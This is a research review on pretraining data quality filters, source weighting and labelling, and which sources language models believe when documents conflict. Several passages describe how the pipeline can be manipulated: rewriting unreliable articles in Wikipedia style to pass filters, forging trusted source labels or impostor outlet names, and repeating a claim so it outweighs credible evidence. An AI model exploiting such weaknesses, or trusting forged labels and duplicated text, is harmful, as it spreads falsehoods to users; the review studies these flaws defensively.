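These effects are modest, and all the factors in the analysis together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. But they add up between a large school in a wealthy city and a small one in a poor rural county. The effect of home values is the least certain, because it stopped being statistically significant when the researchers controlled for students' race or local voting.

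Subject made a much bigger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" cost 5. (The OpenOrca classifier favored short documents, so two "quality" filters can disagree even about length.)

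Gururangan and colleagues compared the quality scores of 9,900 articles from news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated high for factual reporting with those of 7,700 articles from outlets it rated low. They found no statistically significant difference, and with so many articles, they would probably have detected any large one.

An article from an unreliable outlet scored 0.93 out of 1 for quality, though it claimed that Germany was starving unvaccinated people to death by getting grocery stores to turn them away. Another, which described the pandemic as a government deception, scored 0.98. It began with official birth statistics, and such formal passages may have raised its score.

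The test can't show how the filter treats true and false articles in general, because the ratings apply to whole outlets and unreliable outlets also publish accurate articles. It does show that the filter would have been little help in identifying poorly rated outlets.

The filter's scores also matched other judgments of quality poorly. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, they had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. The scores varied far more with the exam question, averaging 0.74 for essays about misleading advertisements and 0.05 for essays about whether to travel in a guided group. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than fan fiction.

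### What FineWeb-Edu rewards

Newer classifiers often learn from a language model's judgments instead of a ready-made trusted set. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of the FineWeb collection. The researchers had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate those scores, and kept the pages that the classifier scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did much better than models trained on FineWeb on exam-style tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

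Llama is instructed to award points for educational content, relevance to school curricula, coherence and clear writing. None of the points depend on whether the page is correct or who published it. A page earns the fourth point only if it is not too advanced for grade-school students, so a careful research paper could score lower than a children's worksheet. The classifier that imitates Llama handles only 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words, so a correction at the bottom of a long article may be outside the part it scores.

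Wettig and colleagues measured how much of the filters' benefit comes from subject and format alone. They sorted a cleaned web crawl into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials, news articles and comment sections, and recorded each filter's mix of the two. They then reproduced each mix with randomly chosen pages and trained billion-parameter models on each selection.

| Training text | Average score on nine tests |
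|---|---|
| Random pages from the cleaned crawl | 51.6 |
| Pages chosen by the FineWeb-Edu classifier | 54.2 |
| Random pages in FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics and formats | 53.8 |
| Pages chosen by the DCLM classifier | 55.1 |
| Random pages in DCLM's mix of topics and formats | 52.8 |

Copying the mix of subjects and page types recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's gain. Most of the benefit on these tests therefore came from including more material such as science, history and reference articles, and little from choosing the better pages on each subject.

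For DCLM's classifier, the mix recovered only 35% of the gain, so the classifier must be picking up something else about individual pages. Wettig and colleagues note that their categories do not capture misspellings or factual errors, and that scoring individual documents might. The experiment can't rule out that the classifier selects more accurate pages, but style explains the rest of the gain at least as well, since the classifier uses words and word pairs and was trained mostly on chatbot conversations.

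Some of DCLM's advantage on tests may come from models having seen the answers in training. For *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English models, researchers hid 35 test documents in a large collection of text and checked where four classifiers ranked them. The paper argues that DCLM's classifier would increase the share of leaked test questions in training data.

The Gaperon developers also trained their own classifier on labels from a language model prompted to assess accuracy as well as clarity, grammar and depth. This classifier did not noticeably favor the test documents. Developers can therefore include accuracy in the labeling criteria, but the labeling model still has to detect errors from the page alone.

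### The same facts in Wikipedia's style

To separate style from content, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia. They instructed the model to keep every fact, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with three classifiers.

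| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| NemoCurator Mixtral (NVIDIA) | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron (NVIDIA) | 1.18 | 1.59 |

At a cut-off of 3, the rewriting let in roughly 5% to 7% of documents that the filters would have excluded, depending on the classifier. (The paper is inconsistent about which one did worst. Its abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but the main text gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu, 5% for NemoCurator Nemotron and over 7% for NemoCurator Mixtral.)

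One of the documents was a chatty review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it. Its FineWeb-Edu score rose from 0.52 to 2.76 once it had a heading and referred to the reviewer as "a user". The score of a blog post inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from slightly below zero to 1.79. A description of a classroom activity on binary code already scored 4.17, and its score hardly changed. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 subject areas, average scores rose in every one.

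Part of the increase may be deserved, because the scoring instructions reward coherence and the rewriting probably made some messy pages easier to follow. The language model may also have changed a few facts. Most of the rejected documents were still rejected after rewriting. But the rewritten tea review contained no more useful information than the original, and a publisher who wanted to get unreliable articles into training data could cheaply rewrite them in the same way.

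Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also had 100 documents each scored by three people using FineWeb-Edu's instructions. The human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's, so some of the problem comes from the labels used to train the classifiers. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most when the text was rewritten, so the gap may be smaller for typical pages.

Classifiers can work in a language they were not trained to judge. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues trained one on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, then used it to choose French web pages. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.88 with those of a classifier trained on French, and a model trained on its selection got a slightly better average test score. Turki and colleagues could not tell whether it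 was detecting something about meaning or just formatting that good text shares across languages. Either way, its training included no examples of good and bad French pages from which it could have learned which French publishers to trust.

These classifiers measure style and subject. They have no information about who edited a text, and they can't check whether it is true. They may still make training data somewhat more accurate by removing spam and other junk, but none of these studies compared the error rate of the pages a filter keeps with that of the pages it discards.

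### False text that looks like good text

Large models may not need much protection from low-quality text. Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models learned more from the filtered text, but larger ones did best when trained for long enough on the unfiltered sample. The larger models could even benefit from extra documents with the words in random order.

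This result may not affect practice for a while. For the full crawl, the researchers estimate that unfiltered text would start to outperform a filtered version at about 10^30 computing operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. They also measured mainly how well the models predicted text, rather than how factual their output was.

Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to do more harm than junk. A model trained often enough on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" should learn the wrong capital, however large it is. The dangerous documents would be false ones that otherwise look like good text, and a filter that selects for style would keep them. If the researchers are right, quality filters mostly remove text that large models could tolerate and keep text that would mislead them.

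They briefly checked how common such documents are by searching Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions and asking GPT-5-mini whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Astronomy questions had an average of 2.03 supporting pages and 0.14 contradicting ones, and the ratio was similar or better in the other three subjects. That is reassuring about textbook facts, but few people have a motive to spread falsehoods about astronomy. Governments do have a motive to promote their own versions of politics and history, and they can pay for good writers.

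General cleaning does not solve this problem. Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets dominated the English state media in FineWeb, even though its developers had already filtered the pages.

Developers who want to exclude propaganda have to look for it separately. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe trying to keep Russian state propaganda out of a model for 34 European languages. They first blocked lists of domains, including sites banned in the EU for spreading propaganda or disinformation, which amounts to giving those sources a weight of zero. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining text. They then had a program sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic, and removed the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, about 5% of the Russian documents. Removing whole topics ignores who published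 an article and whether it is true, so they must also have lost some accurate Russian-language reporting on the war.

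## Does weighting or labelling sources in pretraining make a model more factual?

TildeOpen's developers blocked whole sites, but most source weighting is milder. A developer can change how much of a source the model trains on, or keep the amounts the same and label each text with its source. Researchers have tried both, but none of the studies reviewed here varied governance alone and measured factuality, so the evidence is indirect and its value depends on what each study measured.

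Some studies report loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. Others report scores on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions, usually exam questions or puzzles about everyday situations. Only a few report factuality, or how often a model's statements about the world are true. Researchers mostly test factuality with short questions that have one checkable answer. A model can improve its loss or benchmark score without becoming more factual. For example, it can lower its loss on a web page full of errors by getting better at predicting the errors.

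### Taking a source away

The simplest way to find out what a source contributes is to train a model without it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, did this with the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. They sorted the sources into nine groups and trained nine models, each on the whole collection minus one group. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They then trained every model further, in the same way, to answer questions and tested it on 27 question sets.

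| Group removed | Share of the training text | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 |
| OpenWeb, a second collection of web pages | 7% | −1.4 |
| PubMed, medical research | 15% | −1.2 |
| Legal texts | 9% | −0.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 |
| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2 |
| Social media and forums | 1% | +0.4 |

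Removing Wikipedia lowered the average score by only 0.3, and removing academic papers didn't lower it at all. Size explains some of this, since the crawl had about 13 times as much text as Wikipedia. Per percentage point of text removed, the average fell by 0.14 for Wikipedia, 0.18 for the crawl and 0.39 for books, which would put Wikipedia about level with ordinary web pages. But the Wikipedia figure is too noisy to rely on. Removing Wikipedia raised the score on one group of tests by 7.2 and lowered it on another by 5.3, so the true average effect could easily be zero.

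Removing a source also doesn't remove its subjects from the training data. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, the model trained without Wikipedia scored 1.3 lower than the full model, the one without books scored 3.5 lower, and the one without the crawl scored 3.2 lower. Longpre and colleagues think the large, varied collections cover most topics anyway. Medicine was a partial exception, because the model without PubMed lost 5.8 on biomedical questions. They advise including as many sources as possible, which is an argument against giving any source a weight of zero without a good reason.

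These are all benchmark results. Many of the 27 tests include a passage that contains the answer, so they measure reading comprehension more than recall.

### The best mixture depends on the test

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *REGMIX*, trained 64 models with a billion parameters each, varying the shares of 17 sources from the Pile, and compared each model's loss on each source with its benchmark scores. Loss on Common Crawl predicted the scores better than loss on Wikipedia, which they had expected to be the best guide because people consider Wikipedia high-quality text and many benchmarks draw on it. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short description, the correlation between Common Crawl loss and the scores was close to 1.

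A model trained only on the crawl averaged 46.8 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 45.1 for a model trained on the source proportions that the Pile's creators chose by hand. A model trained on proportions found by the automatic search that Liu and colleagues proposed averaged 47.3.

This is a good reason to doubt that Wikipedia deserves extra weight just for being Wikipedia. It is much weaker evidence about factual accuracy, because the study measured only loss and benchmarks, and many of the benchmarks test common sense or reading. A web crawl contains a lot of text about people cooking, shopping and fixing things, so it is not surprising that training on it helps a model predict what happens next in a description of someone washing a dog.

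Wettig and colleagues used a version of the same search to choose shares of topics and formats, and the results varied widely by test. For MMLU, the exam-style test, the search greatly increased the share of science and technology. For HellaSwag, it favored tutorials and pages about hobbies and fashion. Shares chosen for both tests together raised the average on nine benchmarks from 51.6 to 54.6. A search aimed at factual questions might produce a different mixture, possibly with a much larger share of Wikipedia or newspapers than these had.

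Wettig and colleagues didn't group documents by website because there were too many sites. Their sample of 200 billion tokens had about 18,500 sites with more than a thousand documents and 14.7 million with fewer. Liu and colleagues used just 100 sites, including en.wikipedia.org and techcrunch.com, and trained 1,000 tiny models on different mixtures of them. They used the results to predict the ranking of 64 new mixtures almost perfectly, even for models 60 times larger. Those larger models still had only 60 million parameters, and the test measured loss, not factual accuracy. A developer interested in governance could group sites by, say, whether anyone outside the owner's control can correct them, and run the same kind of search over a few groups instead of millions of sites.

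### More Wikipedia, more right answers

Several newer experiments do measure factuality. They use SimpleQA, whose creators chose short questions about obscure facts that would be hard for language models to answer. All of these experiments add training text that a language model has written from existing documents.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), researchers had a model restate Wikipedia's articles in many ways, producing a trillion tokens, well over a hundred times the length of the encyclopedia. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four passes through this text, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary training data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes a smaller test, in which NVIDIA added questions generated from Wikipedia to the last 100 billion tokens of a training run. *WRAP++* (2026) and *AFCS* (2026) each compare a new method of rewriting documents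 with older ones.

| Experiment | What the researchers added | SimpleQA before | SimpleQA after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Active Reading*, 8 billion parameters | Wikipedia restated at great length | 7.3% | 23.5% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a partly trained smaller model | Questions made from Wikipedia | 40.2% | 50.2% |
| *WRAP++*, 7 billion parameters | Text that combines related Wikipedia articles | 34.8% | 49.1% |
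| *AFCS*, 7 billion parameters | Text built around single facts | 3.6% | 5.6% |

The rows aren't comparable. NVIDIA turned the questions into multiple choice, which makes them much easier, and *WRAP++* counts a question as right if any of 128 attempts is correct.

The first result is impressive because the 8-billion-parameter model beat Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama, which scored 17.1%. The gains on more ordinary questions were smaller, from 29.0% to 31.2% on Natural Questions and from 64.3% to 68.5% on TriviaQA. So giving a model a lot more text derived from Wikipedia can make it more factual, and developers who want a model to know obscure facts have a good reason to do it.

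It is hard to credit Wikipedia's governance with these gains, because the experiment changed the source, the rewriting and the amount of repetition all at once. *WRAP++* suggests that rewriting and volume matter a great deal. Using the same Wikipedia articles, an older rewriting method raised the score from 34.8% to 39.6%, while the new one reached 49.1% and produced about 15 times as much text. In NVIDIA's test, some of the gain may come from practice, since both the added text and the test included multiple-choice questions.

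SimpleQA also favours Wikipedia. Most of its questions can be answered directly from Wikipedia, according to *WRAP++*, so the test is convenient for studying how models learn from Wikipedia but poor for comparing it with other sources. A model trained on a century of a regional newspaper might know just as many true things and still score very low. None of these experiments gave another source the same treatment. Rewriting Britannica or Grokipedia at the same length and testing the result would have been much more informative about who should run an encyclopedia.

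### A marker on the useful facts

Labelling adds information about a text's source without changing how much of that source a model is trained on. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, notes that developers normally train models on text with no information about its source, so anything the models learn about telling sources apart has to come mostly from superficial features of style. The paper suggests training with labels as one thing to try.

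Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented people to test how much a label could help. They gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work, and had a program turn these facts into short biographies. Because they had made up every fact, they could calculate how much knowledge a trained model had stored.

In the main experiment, one-eighth of the training text was useful and the rest was junk. The useful part covered a limited number of people, and the model saw each fact about them 100 times. The junk was biographies from a pool of 100 million people, so many that a typical person might never appear.

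| Training text | Times the model saw each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 100% |
| Seven-eighths junk | 100 | 5% |
| Seven-eighths junk | 300 | 33% |
| Seven-eighths junk | 1,000 | 77% |
| Seven-eighths junk, marker on the useful text | 100 | 50% |
| Seven-eighths junk, marker on the useful text | 300 | 100% |

The marker was a single special token at the start of each useful biography, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to putting "wikipedia.org" before every paragraph of Wikipedia. Although nobody told the model what the token meant, adding it increased the useful knowledge stored about tenfold when the model saw each fact 100 times. Marking the junk data instead also worked.

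The word "junk" is a little misleading, because the junk biographies were no less true than the useful ones and had the same style. The only difference was that their facts were hardly ever repeated, so the model could not learn them. When the junk consisted of biographies of just 1,000 people, repeated many times, it did no harm.

The marker therefore helped the model concentrate on facts that recur, whether or not they are true. By this standard, a government-scripted article reprinted by hundreds of newspapers would count as excellent training data. The experiment measured stored knowledge, which is closer to factuality than loss or benchmarks are, but only for invented people and in small models. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that, with domain names on every page, a model could work out for itself which sites are rich in knowledge. That is plausible, but learning this for millions of websites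 is much harder than learning from the one perfectly reliable marker they tested.

### Labeling real web pages

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) introduced MeCo, a method that puts the site's domain before each document for the first 90% of training. The model could use the domain to predict the document but was not scored on predicting the domain itself. For the last 10%, they left the domains out so that the finished model would work without them.

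The last phase, in which the model trains without labels, is essential. A model that saw labels throughout training averaged only 50.3 on ten benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 55.7 for a model that had never seen any. With the full method, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 after 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to do as well, even though the labels did not lower the loss.

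One of the ten benchmarks, TruthfulQA, bears on factuality. It asks questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The score rose from 35.2 to 38.5. This is the closest result to a measure of factuality in this work on labels, but I would not base a policy on it.

An ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens and a model trained on text selected by a quality classifier both scored 37.8. The test used at most 1,000 questions and each model was trained once, so much of the 3.3-point difference could be due to chance. The score on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects, rose only from 36.1 to 36.3. TruthfulQA and one other test account for 85% of the total gain, and three of the ten scores fell.

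Gao and colleagues also tested the trained model with a label before the question. These are the scores with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Label before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org, an anonymous message board | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com, a trivia site | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

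All four are benchmarks of school science or common sense. The model evidently learned that different sites call for different kinds of answers. But the label doesn't have to name a reliable source, or even a real one. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com, chosen to suit each test, raised the average over all ten benchmarks from 56.7 to 57.2. The same addresses made almost no difference to a model trained without labels (55.7 and 55.8). Questions on a quiz site are probably followed by correct answers, and the model continues the text accordingly.

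In another experiment, which matters more for governance, Gao and colleagues replaced every domain with a random string, so that en.wikipedia.org became, for example, "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The average stayed at 56.7, so labels that showed only which documents came from the same place helped as much as labels that named the place. Labels that gave a document's topic in two or three words did about as well, at 56.6, while labels with only the last part of the domain, such as "org", did worse, at 56.2.

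The researchers suggest two explanations. The model may learn which groups of documents are most useful and concentrate on those, or the labels may just help it organize the training text, regardless of quality. Only the first would be source weighting, and the experiments don't show which is right.

### Which labels help?

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of label on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The full web address of each page worked best. The model trained with web addresses reached the final benchmark average of the model trained without labels after 60 billion tokens. It also had a lower loss.

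The benefit appeared only when the researchers put five worked examples before each test question. The average score over nine benchmarks was then 47.8 with addresses and 46.7 without. With no examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. The researchers also could not reproduce the MeCo result. Their version of that method scored 46.7, the same as ordinary training, perhaps because they used different data and testing software.

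Labeling each page with its quality score did not improve the average, and adding the score to the address canceled the address's benefit. The scores were FineWeb-Edu's ratings of educational value, so this did not test reliability labels. They were also very coarse, because filtering left only pages scored 3, 4 or 5.

In a November 2025 follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues tested whether coarseness was the problem, using the same model size and the same nine benchmarks.

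| Label before each document | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Quality score of 3, 4 or 5 | 46.6 |
| Quality score in steps of a tenth | 47.3 |
| One of 576 combinations of topic and format | 46.7 |
| Free description of topic and format | 47.3 |
| Domain only | 47.2 |
| Full address | 47.7 |
| Five new tokens with no meaning, the same for every document | 47.1 |

Finer labels did help where coarse ones had not. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to label sources by governance, because a label such as "state broadcaster" or "volunteer encyclopedia" would be about as coarse as a label can get. (A coarse quality score did help a little, at 47.1, when it came after the document and the model had to predict it.)

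In the last row of the table, every document was labelled with the same five meaningless tokens, which carry no information about the source. The model trained with domain names scored only a tenth of a point higher, far too small a difference to show that identifying the publisher helps. The researchers found that the model's use of the meaningless tokens varied with the quality of the document, so it may have learned something like its own quality score.

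### When labels do harm

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that training a model with labels could be a problem when prompts are short and don't say what kind of website the answer should resemble. Most people ask chatbots questions this way.

The researchers trained models on artificial languages. A program built each sentence in five stages, using one of two sets of rules at each stage, so there were 32 possible grammars. For some models, half of the training sentences began with a label identifying the rules used at one, three or all five stages. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled sentence and checked whether it could finish the sentence grammatically.

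| Stages revealed by the label | Accuracy after 5 tokens | After 10 tokens | After 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

A model that gets the grammar from a label in half of its training sentences has less practice at inferring it from the text. Given only five tokens, the models trained with detailed labels could not identify which grammar the text followed. Given 25 tokens, they did as well as the other models or slightly better. Their average loss on text without labels was no different from that of the other models, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the problem.

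This fits the finding that full addresses helped only when the prompt included worked examples, which make it longer. But the study tested grammar in made-up languages, and it measured neither factuality nor performance on ordinary benchmarks. Chatbots are also trained further after pretraining, and Gao and colleagues did not examine how that training interacts with labels. The models in all these labelling experiments had at most 8 billion parameters.

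### Can a model learn which source to believe?

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn that one source is more reliable than another and then believe that source more. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, they further trained Pythia, a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

The experiment used 4,000 famous people and six questions about each, with the names replaced by random aliases. Cleopatra might become "xyz", and one training example would then be a question about what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". Other examples were definitions that matched an alias to a person. Each began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings.

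In the first stage, definitions with one tag were always right, and definitions with the other were always wrong. If a definition with the first tag said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. If the definition had the second tag, the answers described somebody else. The model saw the definitions and the questions as separate documents and was not told what the tags meant.

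In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases for new people, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one. This stage included no questions, so nothing in it trained the model to treat the two tags differently. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model's answers followed the definitions with the reliable tag more often than those with the unreliable one.

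So the model had learned something about the two "sources" that changed how it learned from them later. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It also appeared in other models, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. It first became noticeable at about a billion parameters and grew with size, so it might be stronger in today's far larger models, though the study did not test any.

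If the same thing happens in ordinary pretraining, developers may not need to set a weight for every source. They could put the domain before each document so that the model can learn which sites are reliable. There are several reasons to be careful about this.

- The model learned whether a tag agreed with the rest of the training data, which is not the same as whether it was true. If most of the data repeats a falsehood, the sources that repeat it will look reliable and the one that corrects it will not.
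- Reputation could override evidence. When the researchers made the tags right 95% of the time instead of always, the model took up wrong definitions with the good tag more than right definitions with the bad tag. A trusted newspaper's rare mistakes might get the same treatment.
- When the researchers asked directly who an alias was, definitions with a brand-new tag did better than those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this, and the oddity disappeared when they combined the two stages. It looks more like distrust of a bad source than extra trust in a good one.
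- The order of the words mattered. The effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition.

The study used a sort of factuality test, checking whether models gave the right answers about invented aliases, but the data were artificial and nearly all of the training came after pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call their datasets toys and say that reproducing the effect with real training data is an important next step. Real websites are also never as consistently right or wrong as these tags were.

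A label that is nearly always right can still be risky. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) describes further training on 8,000 common-sense questions, each with a cue pointing to one of the possible answers. The researchers varied how often the cue was right, but always trained the model to give the correct answer. In the words of the paper's title, reliable metadata can "silently control model behavior". If a model learns to rely on source labels in this way, anyone who can forge a trusted label can exploit that reliance.

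### What a direct test would need

A developer could test the effect of governance by training two copies of a model on equal amounts of text about the same subjects, from sources that differ only in who can correct or overrule them. Such sources are hard to find because newspapers with a strong corrections process also tend to have more money, better writers and a better reputation. Having one program rewrite all the articles in the same style would remove the differences in prose, but not in what reporters had time to find out.

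Waight and colleagues came fairly close to testing this with their matched sets of scripted and unscripted Chinese news, but they did not measure accuracy. They could have got at least a partial answer by using the same two sets of articles with a list of factual questions that independent researchers had checked.

The test questions would have to come from neither set of sources, or the test would favor one of them, as SimpleQA favors Wikipedia. They should include some that the sources get wrong, because a model that has learned more from a source will also repeat more of its mistakes. The test would need several runs of each model, since many differences in this field are around one percentage point.

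Small models make such a test affordable but may know too little to show a difference. The 7-billion-parameter model in *AFCS* answered only 3.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly before its extra training. At that level, the scores would hardly change even if two sources differed considerably in accuracy, so the researchers would need a larger model or easier questions.

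## Which sources do models already believe when documents conflict?

After training, language models prefer some sources to others, which affects their answers when documents disagree. A developer who weighted sources by governance would be adding those weights on top of these preferences.

Early research on conflicting documents mostly ignored who published them. Wan and others (2024) studied how relevance and style affect which evidence models accept. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) point out this gap and test directly whether the source of the evidence matters.

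### Invented facts from invented sources

If a model chooses the New York Times's claim over a blog's, it may have memorized the fact. Schuster and colleagues ruled this out by using fictional facts and sources. In each test, a model is given two tables about the same made-up person, building or event. The tables differ in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model has to choose between two equally plausible values.

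The researchers first record the probability that the model gives to answer A when neither table has a source. They then attribute one table to, say, a civil registry and the other to a social media user, and record the probability again. The source preference is the change:

source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

Suppose the model gives answer A a probability of 55% at first and 70% once it comes from the registry. The model then prefers the registry to the social media user by 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes any tendency to pick A for other reasons. The researchers also run every test with the tables in the opposite order, because position can affect the choice.

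One study tested 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on 7,440 pairs of tables. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individual people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Every model also preferred a table with any source, even a random username, to one marked "No source available".

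"Government" in this experiment means bodies such as a civil registry, an obvious place to look up a date of birth. So the result doesn't show that models would believe a state broadcaster over an independent newspaper.

All the models also leaned towards newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

The models could have picked a side only because the test forced them to, so the researchers repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered", which would have been the sensible reply. Most models gave this option little probability, in some cases under 1%, and 11 of the 13 still ranked the four kinds of source in the same order.

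### Saying it twice

Repeating a claim was enough to reverse this order. Schuster and colleagues presented conflicts between a government agency and social media users in three ways and measured how much each way shifted the models' preference.

| How the social media claim appears | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 |
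| Two users named above a single copy | 6.2 |

In the first two cases, every model favored the social media claim. In the third, the models still preferred the government agency, although two users supported the claim, as in the first case. The models responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of users supporting the claim.

Web searches often return several copies of the same text. Chinese newspapers, for example, print government-scripted articles, and a search might return three copies of one alongside a single independent report. If the result holds for real articles, the three copies could outweigh the report, even if the model would have preferred the independent newspaper over any one of them.

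Telling the models that repetition should not influence their choice helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. The researchers then further trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. They also instructed it to consider credibility. When the repeated table had no source and the other came from a government agency, the effect of repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency.

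That is a large improvement, but it comes from one small model on an artificial task. The researchers acknowledge that deleting the duplicate table would have worked as well. Real web pages repeat each other in different words, and sometimes two pages agree because two reporters checked independently. A system that ignored all repetition would discard that evidence.

### The same article under different names

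*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models favor particular real news outlets. The models were given pairs of news stories with the same meaning, each attributed to a different outlet, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the text would choose each outlet about half the time. Most of the larger models had clear favorites, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly.

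The preferences also depended on the subject. In a version with research papers, the New England Journal of Medicine won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health but only 19% when they were about computer vision. This is sensible, and a single reliability score for the journal could not reproduce it.

In a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues had models choose among three articles about the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The test used 3,855 events from the news site AllSides. Showing the outlets' names instead of hiding them changed the choices substantially, as did swapping the names. The models chose articles with a right-leaning perspective much more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Most of the larger models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets.

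Telling the models not to favor any source had little effect and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Instructions worked better when they gave the model a criterion. In a shopping test, telling GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritize price raised how often it chose the cheapest seller from 48.4% to 70%. Developers may therefore find it easier to add a criterion than to remove a preference the model already has.

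Names can mislead models as well. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Models generally treated an outlet's name and web address alike if the two looked similar. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this by choosing a name close to a trusted one. Weighting sources by governance would have the same weakness if the program credited the impostor with the real outlet's editorial rules.

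### Recognizing a bad source and using it anyway

The models in *The SMeL Test* could correctly identify which sources were better when asked directly. The benchmark tests whether they apply this ability. GPT-4o wrote documents about made-up government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and each document came with a web address. The models had instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources.

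There were three tasks. In the first, the only document with the answer was untrustworthy, so the correct response was "I don't know." In the second, a good source and a bad one gave different numbers. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary without using anything from the bad source. These are the error rates when the bad source was the message board 4chan and the good source, if the task had one, was Britannica.

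| Model | Repeated 4chan's answer | Failed to give Britannica's answer | Used 4chan in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They were much better at resolving contradictions, but two of them still repeated 4chan almost every time nothing contradicted it. The models seem to have used their knowledge of sources mainly to choose between documents, and seldom to reject one. So in retrieval, a bad page does the most damage when it is the only one on a topic.

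Even comparing the sources didn't always help. In one version, the researchers inserted conflicting details about a person's clothing into real news articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes replied that it didn't know, even while explaining that the Reuters article was more trustworthy. In the summary task, its reasoning described a fan fiction story as not a factual source, but its summary still included a grant program that only the story mentioned.

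### Have newer models improved?

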